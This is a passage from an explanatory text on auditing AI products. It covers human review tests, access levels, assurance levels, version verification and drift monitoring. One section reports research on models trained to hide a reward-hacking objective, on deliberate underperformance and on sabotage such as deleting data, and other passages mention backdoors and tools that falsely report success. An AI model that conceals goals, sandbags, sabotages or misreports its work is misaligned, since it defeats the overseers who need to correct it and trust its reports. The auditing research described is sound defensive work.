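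Once people can see the output, their reactions can distort the measurement. The definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used depends partly on whether a clinician ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert could prompt those orders, which would make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert look correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large distortion less likely. They also ran the old version silently so they could compare both versions on the same patients. Testing both silently would have been cleaner, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

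Testing with a small group of users can also miss a fault that appears only under certain conditions. Anthropic released its changes to small groups first, but its checks did not catch the three faults. The first users should therefore cover every device, file type, language and setting that the product supports.

### Testing whether people can correct the product

Companies often rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Vadlamani and colleagues describe audits of how people understand, trust and respond to a model's recommendations. They find no good benchmarks for this, but an auditor can still test it directly.

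The auditor should first check whether a person can correct the product's decisions. That person must see the decision, have enough information and time to judge it, and have the authority to change it, and the change must take effect. The screener would fail the first requirement because recruiters see only the applicants who passed. If the integrator added a list of rejected applicants, the auditor could ask a recruiter to reverse one rejection in a test copy, then check that the applicant reached the interview list.

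The auditor should next test whether people correct the product's mistakes. Suppose the auditor takes 40 past applications from well-qualified people, gives them falsely low scores and mixes them with several hundred others. Recruiters who see the scores choose 12 of the 40 for interview. Similar recruiters who read the same applications without scores choose 28. The low scores apparently led recruiters to overlook 16 people they would otherwise have chosen. The auditor should also count how often recruiters reverse correct scores, because someone who ignored the product would do well if the auditor counted only the planted errors.

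If recruiters miss most of the planted errors, the integrator should not present their review as a safeguard. The integrator could hide the scores until a recruiter has formed an opinion, or show fewer applications at a time, and then repeat the test.

Recruiters have to take part in these tests, and an expert in the job should help to choose the planted errors. End-users can report problems that engineers would miss, and they led or helped to lead about 40% of the audits in Davis and colleagues' review. But an employer should not expect its recruiters to admit that they approve every score without reading the résumé, which the planted errors would reveal.

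### Faults between several AI systems

Davis and colleagues give the example of a language model that summarises patient records for a second model, whose risk predictions influence treatment. A summary could leave out a drug allergy and still read well, and the risk model may perform well on complete records, so both models could pass when tested separately.

To find the fault, an auditor could give the risk model the original records and then the summaries, and compare its predictions. The auditor could also remove one important fact from a summary and check whether the risk model produces a warning about incomplete information. When the predictions differ, a clinician would have to judge whether the difference matters for treatment.

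Both suppliers need to take part, because one can't see why the summary omitted the allergy and the other can't see how the risk model used what remained. Managers have to arrange this in their contracts before the audit. Suppliers and integrators rarely work together on an audit. The audits of general-purpose AI that Davis and colleagues reviewed usually examined either the original model or its later use, so neither kind could follow a fault through the whole chain.

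Systems that depend on the same supplier can also fail together. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. The only way to appeal was an online form. The screener's auditor could test for a similar failure by cutting off a test copy's access to the supplied model and checking that applications wait in a queue or go to recruiters. If the employer's scheduling agent uses the same model, the auditor should cut off access for both systems at once.

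### Products built on language models

A product built on a language model usually has several parts that can change its behaviour while the model stays the same. The table gives a typical fault and a useful test for each:

| Part | Typical fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions (standing directions that accompany each request) | A line that makes answers shorter also makes them worse | Remove one line at a time and repeat the same tasks |
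| Retrieval (a search for documents to give the model) | The model relies on an outdated document | Put an old and a current version in the collection and check which one the answer follows |
| Tools (programs that the model can operate) | The product reports that it sent an email when the tool failed | Make the tool return an error, then compare the product's report with the tool's log |
| Filters (checks that block certain inputs or outputs) | The filter blocks harmless text in one language | Send harmless and harmful examples in every language and file format |
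| Supplier updates | The new model uses the scoring scale differently | Run the same cases on the old and new models before switching |

An update can cause problems even when the new model is just as good as the old one. If the update raised every applicant's score by four points, the ranking would stay the same, but everyone who used to score between 66 and 69 would now pass the screener's cut-off of 70, so the integrator would have to adjust it. After the infrastructure faults of 2025, Anthropic warned that its repair might lead a few users to readjust a setting that controls how Claude chooses words.

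A second incident at Anthropic, in the spring of 2026, involved only these surrounding parts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse for some users:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users complained and it reversed the change on April 7.
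- On March 26, it introduced a feature that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made this happen at every later step, so the tool became forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16, it added an instruction that limited the length of answers. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss, but a broader set later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

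The change that caused the forgetfulness bug had passed code reviews by people and software, tests of individual parts and end-to-end tests. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions even when staff tested public versions. An end-to-end test covers only the situations it includes, so the auditor has to add pauses, interruptions and very long sessions if users will have them.

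Outsiders helped to document the problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude Code had shifted from researching first towards editing code immediately. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. An integrator that keeps similar records can give an auditor evidence of how its product behaves in long, real sessions.

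Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system instructions and have more of its staff use the public version. For changes that might reduce quality, it promised a waiting period and a gradual release.

### The comparison with aerospace

Davis and colleagues take aerospace as their model for these audits. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed shortly after take-off in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The review attributes the crashes mainly to two integration failures. Boeing had updated and deployed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the errors it could cause. Testing the software alone could not have shown whether a crew would respond correctly.

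The aerospace industry has used system integration audits since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues identify three conditions that such an audit has to meet:

- An independent, external auditor carries it out.
- The auditor follows a traceable process based on a standard or certification scheme.
- The evidence comes from the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system needs a test of the whole system.

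The AI audits in the review mostly fall short of the first two conditions. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard. According to the review, the audits meet the third condition, but this is partly because of how the researchers chose the documents.

The third condition applies well to AI. The screener's unequal pass rates, the misrouted Claude requests and the late sepsis alerts all came from connections that a test of one component would miss. The need for staff training applies too, since a hospital can't expect nurses to use a risk score well if nobody has told them when it is unreliable.

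The comparison is weaker in other ways. Aircraft makers can specify what a control system should do in far more detail than an integrator can specify a good answer to every possible question. They also approve design changes before an aircraft flies, whereas Anthropic's system instruction for Claude Code lasted only four days. A crash is noticed and investigated, but an applicant whom the screener wrongly rejects may never find out. Strict auditing also does not guarantee safety, since aerospace audits were already mandatory when the 737 MAX entered service.

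A full aerospace regime would be excessive for a tool that suggests email subject lines. For the screener, it seems reasonable to borrow the aerospace requirements for system-level tests and a record that links each test to a claim. A product that controls medical treatment or machinery should also have an independent auditor and a formal review before each significant change.

### Who answers for a fault in the supplied model

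The company that integrates the hiring screener may be unable to inspect the model it buys, but it still decides to use that model for hiring, chooses the cut-off and sells the finished product. It should therefore answer to the employer for the product's behaviour, even when the model's supplier caused the fault. An integrator that can't find enough evidence that a model is suitable can choose another one or keep a person in charge of the decision.

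The supplier should be responsible for what only it can control, including accurate information about the model's limits, notice of changes, and prompt reports of faults such as those Anthropic described. The employer is responsible for using the product as intended and giving recruiters time to review its output. If the employer lowers the cut-off or connects a scheduling agent without telling the integrator, it should be responsible for the consequences.

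The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation about a model's abilities and limits, but it exempts many open-source models. Its rules for high-risk products, which will cover hiring tools but have yet to take effect, also call for a written agreement on the information and technical access the integrator needs. Davis and colleagues argue that the Act still leaves too much of the burden on integrators. They add that it's unclear how far integrators can modify a model before they take on further legal duties.

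Suppliers often cite trade secrets to refuse access. Davis and colleagues reply that other industries have solved this problem. For example, the authorities participating in an international audit programme for medical devices have full access to the systems they audit. This is a strong argument for letting auditors see confidential material under strict rules, but it doesn't show that every integrator should receive a copy of the model.

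Until integrators have better legal rights, they depend mainly on their contracts. The screener's integrator could ask for 30 days' notice of any update, continued use of the old model during that time, and access to the supplier's engineers when a test fails. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. In that case, the auditor should list in the report the faults that the integrator could detect but not explain, so the employer can decide whether to accept the risk.

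## Access to the system, and confirming that the audited version is the one in use

An integrator without access to a supplied model's internals may be able to detect a fault but not explain it. Outside auditors often have the same problem with an entire product. Their access limits what they can conclude, and their conclusions are useful only if people use the version they examined.

### What each kind of access supports

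Black-box, grey-box and white-box access all concern the model itself. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to information about how a company developed and uses a system. An auditor can have this alongside any of the other three.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor might conclude about the résumé screener |
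|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit résumés and read the scores | Changing the names on 300 résumés moved the average score by less than one point |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible score | The model leans slightly towards one group, even where the final scores are equal |
| White-box | Also examine the weights and internal calculations, and train the model further | A particular part of the model responds to signs of an applicant's sex |
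| Outside-the-box | Read documents, code, logs and training data, and question staff | The model learned from past hiring decisions that favoured one group |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but not that a system has none, because nobody can try every input. A model with a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a secret phrase, would look normal to an auditor who never typed that phrase. A black-box auditor also can't test a product's parts separately. If hidden text in an application doesn't change a résumé screener's output, the auditor can't tell whether the model was unaffected by it or a filter removed it.

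White-box access helps an auditor find faults more efficiently. The auditor can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use it to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this with an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor can also train a model on a few new examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

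An auditor with black-box access can test whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics only by comparing its answers to users who say they are conservative or liberal. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal calculations differ between the two groups. If a well-designed classifier can't distinguish the groups from those calculations, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample answers. A classifier that can distinguish them doesn't prove pandering, since a model could represent a user's politics without acting on it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for such checks are still imperfect.

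*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The main advantage of this access is that the results describe how the actual system behaves, whatever its internal design. An auditor who had only documents could end up judging a description that doesn't match the actual system.

Queries alone can reveal a lot about small models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 models that predicted outcomes for stroke patients from 25 clinical variables. They had planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra could only submit data for invented patients and read the predictions, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Giving it the weights of two neural networks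 barely improved its description of them.

But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that could be checked failed the researchers' test. Most of the failures described a real effect that was too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The planted flaws were also large, the instructions named the three kinds to look for, and a program written for the task found all 24 of them. An auditor of a language model usually doesn't know what kind of fault to expect, and a language model accepts any text, whereas the model in this test accepted 25 values.

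### Documents, logs, training data and interviews

If the screener gives lower scores to people who took a career break, tests can measure the effect but not explain it. The training data might show that recruiters used to reject such applicants, and the design documents might show whether the developers knew. The company's own test results help the auditor focus on what the developers overlooked. The company's code also saves the auditor time, since finding the right settings for further training can take a developer weeks.

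Logs record what happened to real applicants, including in situations that no auditor thought to test. For the screener, they could show how many files the extractor failed to read and how often recruiters overruled a score. Interviews help the auditor compare policy with practice. For example, the auditor may learn that a manager ticked every box on a release checklist after the launch.

Most of this material comes from the company under audit, which could leave out the damaging parts. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random and comparing internal documents with public ones. They also want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as in financial auditing, if a company refuses access without a good reason, which means counting the missing evidence against the company.

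### Experiments with hidden objectives

Researchers can measure how much access helps auditors by running an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a prominent one in 2025. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they gave a language model a hidden objective by training it to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. The auditing teams, who did not know the objective, used behavioural tests, tools for inspecting the model's internals and analysis of its training data.

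Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team that failed had no access to it. Since only one team lacked access, the game can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill. A real fault might also leave fainter traces in the training data than a planted one.

Researchers at Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, they report that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and for inspecting the model's internals were both important. The researchers had also used this task to develop the agent, so the figures may be too favourable.

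Sheshadri and colleagues' larger test, with 56 altered models, gave less support to white-box tools. On models that had learned their planted behaviour from written descriptions and were trained less strongly to hide it, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly to hide their behaviour, the tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points. One tool, which pushed the models towards honesty, often made them report faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. The best tools didn't need access to the model's internals, but they did need control over the format of the text the model receives, which a public chat page doesn't offer.

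Black-box access was not enough in another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Knowing how a company uses a model can also help auditors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An auditing agent then ran about 2,100 test conversations, some of which resembled the company's internal programming work. A researcher with two hours to review the results correctly identified the three saboteurs and the two harmless models mixed in with them.

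The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when summarising thousands of them. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The saboteurs made no effort to hide, so the experiment doesn't show that such an audit would catch a careful one.

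So far, these experiments support access to training data more strongly than access to weights. If the screener's auditor had to choose, they would probably do better to ask for the data and logs first.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much evidence supports its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

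| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; the raw scores behind its choice of words; some internal information and written statements | Private tests, limited red-teaming, document review and interviews with key staff | Achievable now |
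| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, and matching the audited model to the deployed one | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any relevant process or employee | Continuous monitoring, research on the models' internals, and review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
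| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and attempts to defeat the checks themselves | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline because auditors can already do it and it provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them, and the conclusion covers one system for a short time. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

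Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more. At this level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they can discover that a company reported only its best test results or ignored its own release rules. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year, and Brundage and colleagues considered neither feasible when they wrote.

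Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive them. Those levels are a reasonable place to start if the main worry is carelessness, but they would not be enough for two rival governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement, which is one of the uses Brundage and colleagues have in mind for AAL-4. The screener's integrator could hardly justify spending any of these sums, but its auditor can still report how long the work took, what access the integrator gave and which statements the auditor did not verify.

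### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, especially if the same firm audits their competitors. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safety measures. Training data and logs may contain personal information that privacy law prevents a company from sharing. These are serious concerns, although Casper and colleagues point out that refusing access also protects a company from embarrassment and legal liability.

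Auditors can work on-site at the developer's premises, under controlled conditions, so that the weights never leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities, is a precedent. Confidentiality agreements, with penalties for breaking them, can cover what the auditor remembers. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaking information than auditors do, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

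With secure remote access, the model stays on the developer's servers and the auditor sends procedures to run on it. In one version, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. But some internal information could allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to object to a particular request, and somebody independent has to settle any dispute.

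The auditor needs protection too, since a developer that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software, made by the organisation OpenMined, that uses enclaves to hide each side's secrets from the other. According to Brundage and colleagues, these trials covered only small systems that were not in production.

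A redacted report keeps sensitive details from the public, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full version. The public version has to state the audit's scope, its level of assurance and any refusal of access, because redactions could otherwise hide the best reasons to doubt the conclusion. The company and the auditor usually negotiate these terms privately, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers.

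The screener's auditor could protect applicants' privacy by analysing their records on the integrator's computers and taking away only the totals for each group.

### Proofs that reveal only the result

A zero-knowledge proof allows a company to prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret information that went into it. For the screener, it could work like this:

1. The integrator publishes a commitment to its model and test data, which is a short code that fixes them without revealing them.
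2. The auditor specifies a check, for example whether the screener meets the four-fifths rule.
3. The integrator runs the check on the committed model and data, and generates a proof along with the result.
4. The auditor verifies the proof and learns only whether the screener passed.

Scaramuzza and colleagues write the general form as *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *C* is the calculation, *x* is the public input, *w* is the secret information and *y* is the public result. The company proves that it has a *w* that makes the equation true.

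Such proofs take a lot of computation to produce because the software has to express every step of the calculation as additions and multiplications. The software uses lookup tables for neural network steps that don't fit this form. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit occasional audits on request. They tried their own system on models for tabular data and on MobileNet v2, a small image-recognition model.

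For a busy service, a company can instead generate proofs for a random sample of requests, which reduces the average computation per request by orders of magnitude. If the company used the wrong model for 5% of requests and the auditor checked 100 at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. At 1% of requests, the chance would fall to 63%. The company must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

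Even methods that need less computation can be slow with language models. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe one that mixes hidden test inputs into the real requests instead of proving each calculation. It took 22.1 seconds in a trial with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023.

A valid proof shows only that the company did the calculation correctly. The integrator could leave every two-column résumé out of the test data and still produce a valid proof. Somebody also has to decide whether it was the right check, and a company cannot prove in advance that its system is free of a fault nobody has defined.

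### Matching the audited version to the deployed one

After an audit, changes to the system instructions, filters or routing rules can make the findings out of date, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". A supplier might also replace the model itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a retrained variant and an entirely different model. A system may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

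The auditor should first record the version of every part that affects the result. For the screener, this includes the text extractor, the model, its instructions and the cut-off. The auditor can also record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that the file is the same.

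A hash can identify the audited model file, but it doesn't prove that the company's servers are running that file. Some hardware can confirm this by signing a record of the software it has loaded. A company that uses a supplier's model only through an API can't calculate the model's hash, so it has to rely on the supplier's version name and the supplier's promise not to change the model behind that name.

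Kareem and Çeliktaş propose attaching version information to every decision. Their software creates a signed record of the input, the result, the model's identifier and the policy version. It links the records with codes, so altering an old record would break the codes that follow. An auditor needs only about three additional codes to confirm that one decision belongs to a log of 10,000. The prototype created about 4,120 records a second, which would be ample for a résumé screener. But the method assumes that the company is honest when it creates each record. A dishonest company could run a cheap model and enter the audited model's identifier.

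An auditor can check whether the product has changed, without relying on the company's records, by retesting it unannounced. Suppose the auditor submits 200 private résumés twice on the day of the audit, and the two sets of scores differ by an average of one point. Three months later, the auditor submits the same résumés through the applicants' upload page, and the new scores differ from the original ones by an average of six points, so something in the product has changed. The integrator must not be able to recognise these résumés, or it could send them to the old version.

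Language models that write text need different tests. *CertClaim* (2026) describes one method that identifies a model from its answers to a few carefully written questions, and another that uses the wrong answers a model repeatedly gives near the limits of its knowledge. Many such methods compare the service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so an honest provider that changes its system instructions can appear to have switched models. An auditor who finds a mismatch should report that the product has changed and ask for the records before accusing anyone of switching models.

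These tests can also miss a real substitution. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only the ordinary user interface, and that methods based only on outputs are often unreliable at detecting realistic substitutions.

An auditor with access to the logs can make a better comparison using live traffic. Suppose the screener passed 40% of applicants during the audit and 48% last month. Either the applicants or the product could have changed. To find out which, the auditor runs a random sample of last month's applications through a saved copy of the audited version. The applicants have changed if the saved copy also passes about 48%, and the product has changed if it passes about 40%.

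This works only if the old version still runs, so the integrator should ask the model's supplier to keep the audited version available until the audit's findings expire.

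## Monitoring after deployment and deciding when to audit again

An audit's findings may no longer be true even if an auditor can prove that the audited version is still running, because the product's users or the world around it may have changed. Monitoring, the repeated measurement of a product in use, can show when a new audit is needed, but it is often missing. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a monitoring plan.

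### Why a sound finding goes out of date

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the users or the relation between inputs and correct answers. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift in data, which the résumé screener could experience as follows:

| Kind of drift | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | A university recommends a two-column template, so the extractor scrambles more résumés |
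| Label shift | How common each correct answer is | A competitor closes, so a larger share of applicants are well qualified |
| Concept drift | The correct answer for the same input | The employer adopts new accounting software, so experience with the old software no longer predicts good work |

Users' habits change too. Recruiters might check the screener's ranking carefully in the first month and accept it without question a year later. The integrator can change the product overnight by updating the model or editing its instructions. A yearly audit would almost certainly miss a change as brief as the Claude Code instruction that lasted four days.

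A product's decisions can distort the data used to monitor it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would return without extra care. Doctors give all 100 a follow-up appointment, and only 15 return. The share of correct warnings seems to have fallen from 30% to 15%, although the model is as good as before and has helped the patients. To avoid this error, an auditor has to adjust for who received the appointments, or the hospital has to assign some appointments at random.

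Other feedback loops make a model look better than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes self-fulfilling loops, in which a model's predictions lead to decisions that confirm them. If the integrator retrained the screener on people recruiters had hired from its shortlists, the new version would learn to select the same kinds of applicants as the old one. Applicants may also learn which phrases raise their scores, and those phrases would then be a poor indicator of skill.

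### From the log to the alert

Monitoring starts with the screener's log, which, for each application, should contain the original file, the extracted text, the score, the cut-off, the version of every component and the recruiter's decision. A shared identifier should link these records. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list logs scattered across different machines as a common obstacle in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The integrator must also keep the log long enough. If an employee's first performance review comes after 12 months and the integrator deletes applications after six, nobody can compare the review with the application.

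Software can count unreadable files and missing scores across all applications, but people can review only a sample. Suppose the screener rejects 6,000 applicants in a month. A recruiter who hasn't seen the scores reads a random 200 of those applications and finds 16 well-qualified people, or 8%. At that rate, the screener rejected about 480 well-qualified applicants that month, with a 95% interval of roughly 250 to 700. The integrator could take more of the sample from just below the cut-off, where mistakes are more likely, but would then have to give each of those applications less weight when estimating the total.

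The sample has to include rejected applicants because the employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. A screener that rejected every good applicant from one group could still have an excellent record among the people hired. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that much research on feedback ignores this gap in the data.

Even for people who were hired, the correct answer may arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and can last years in medicine. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm set to go off when the precision of a mental-health model (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell by more than 5%. The alarm sounded shortly after the decline began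 when answers were instant, but with realistic delays of months to years it never sounded during the simulation.

The integrator can fill part of the gap with faster substitutes, such as the recruiter's review of rejected applications. Another common method estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model is 80% confident on average, and its confidence has been reliable in the past, about 80% of its answers should be right. But Solozobov points out that concept drift makes the confidence unreliable and that the method then typically overestimates performance.

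Delayed outcomes can also bias a result if bad outcomes are reported sooner than good ones. An employer may dismiss a poor hire within a month but wait a year to confirm that someone is good at the job. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), delays don't invalidate its monitoring test as long as they are unrelated to the outcomes. The screener's integrator could meet that condition by assessing every new hire at six months, including those who have left.

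With these data, the integrator can track five kinds of statistics:

- technical failures, such as unreadable files
- the mix of inputs, such as résumé formats
- outputs, including the pass rate and impact ratio
- recruiters' behaviour, such as how often they overrule the ranking
- outcomes, such as the number of qualified people rejected

It should also calculate the important figures for each group, because an overall figure can hide a decline, as it did with the misrouted Claude requests.

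Somebody then has to act on the results. Feng and colleagues assume that alerts go to a quality assurance team, which looks for the cause and chooses a remedy. In practice there may be no such arrangement. A participant in one of the workshops that informed Rao and colleagues' report said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". For the screener, an alert about a surge in unreadable files should reach an engineer within the hour, and the product should send those files to recruiters in the meantime. An alert about a fall in the impact ratio should go to someone outside the product team who has the authority to suspend automatic rejections. The employer needs to know about any fault that may have prevented applicants from getting an interview.

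### The population stability index

A common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, a bank may have to wait 12 months to learn which customers default, but it can see immediately whether its applicants have changed. The index compares the share of cases in each category at two times:

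PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

where *q* is a category's share at the time of the audit, *p* is its share now, and Σ means adding up the results for all categories. If nothing has changed, the index is zero. For the formats of résumés that applicants send to the screener, it might look like this:

| Format | Share at the audit | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
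| Two columns | 30% | 40% | 0.029 |
| Scanned image | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.092 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means significant change that requires action. The screener's PSI would fall just inside the lowest band, even though a third more of its applicants now use the layout that its extractor scrambles.

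In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) explains that these thresholds have no statistical justification because they ignore the number of applications and categories. Yurdakul and Naranjo published a better test in 2021. It multiplies the index by *nm* ÷ (*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories. With three categories, the 5% threshold is 5.99. If each sample contains 1,000 applications, the screener's result is 500 × 0.092 = 46, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 applications in each sample, the result is 4.6, which could be due to chance.

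The rule of thumb can also raise false alarms. With ten categories and 100 applications in each sample, the index would average about 0.18 even if nothing had changed.

The chi-square test has the opposite weakness: with very large samples, it detects differences too small to matter. An auditor should consider the size of a change as well as its statistical significance. Monitoring many features also causes false alarms. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tracked 22 features with a similar measure and produced occasional alerts before any drift began. Ba recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for false alarms that come from monitoring many features.

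The PSI's most serious limitation is that it can't detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. Solozobov added artificial drift to about 590,000 card transactions and monitored them without using the labels that showed which were fraudulent. A combination of indicators detected every change in the inputs, but missed changes in what counted as fraud when the inputs stayed the same. No method that examines only the inputs could have found those changes. Fraudsters exploit this limitation by making their transactions resemble legitimate ones.

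The index also doesn't show what caused a change or whether it matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a credit model that treats recent enquiries by lenders as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks every potential customer, they all gain an extra enquiry and look riskier, although their ability to repay hasn't changed. A high PSI is a reason to investigate, but finding out whether the product has become less accurate requires comparing its outputs with the correct answers.

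### The problem of repeated looks

Repeating a test every month raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many groups does. Suppose the auditor uses each month's new applications to check whether the screener passes two groups at different rates, at a 5% significance level. If the rates do not really differ, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46% after 12 independent tests and 95% after five years.

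A Bonferroni correction works only if the auditor fixes the number of tests in advance. For monitoring without an end date, the auditor could halve the significance threshold with each test, using 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. By the twelfth month the threshold would be about 0.001%, and the test would detect only very large differences.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks at the results. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the screener treats two groups differently. In each round, the auditor takes the next applicant from each group and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

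1 + λ × (result for group A − result for group B)

The gambler chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the results. A positive λ is a bet that group A passes more often, and a negative λ is a bet on group B. With λ fixed at 0.2, the first five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Group A | Group B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Reject | 1.2 | $1.20 |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | $1.20 |
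| 3 | Reject | Pass | 0.8 | $0.96 |
| 4 | Pass | Reject | 1.2 | $1.15 |
| 5 | Pass | Reject | 1.2 | $1.38 |

The running total is called the wealth process. If both groups have the same pass rate, no betting strategy can make the gambler's wealth grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every applicant and report a difference as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test.

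If the true pass rates are 40% and 30%, a typical run of 280 pairs would include 78 where only the group A applicant passed and 50 where only the group B applicant did. The gambler would then have 1.2⁷⁸ × 0.8⁵⁰, or about $21, which is enough to report a difference. This gambler was lucky to choose the right direction and a nearly ideal bet. Chugg and colleagues instead start with a bet of zero and use a formula to adjust it after each round. As with a one-off test, a gap half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

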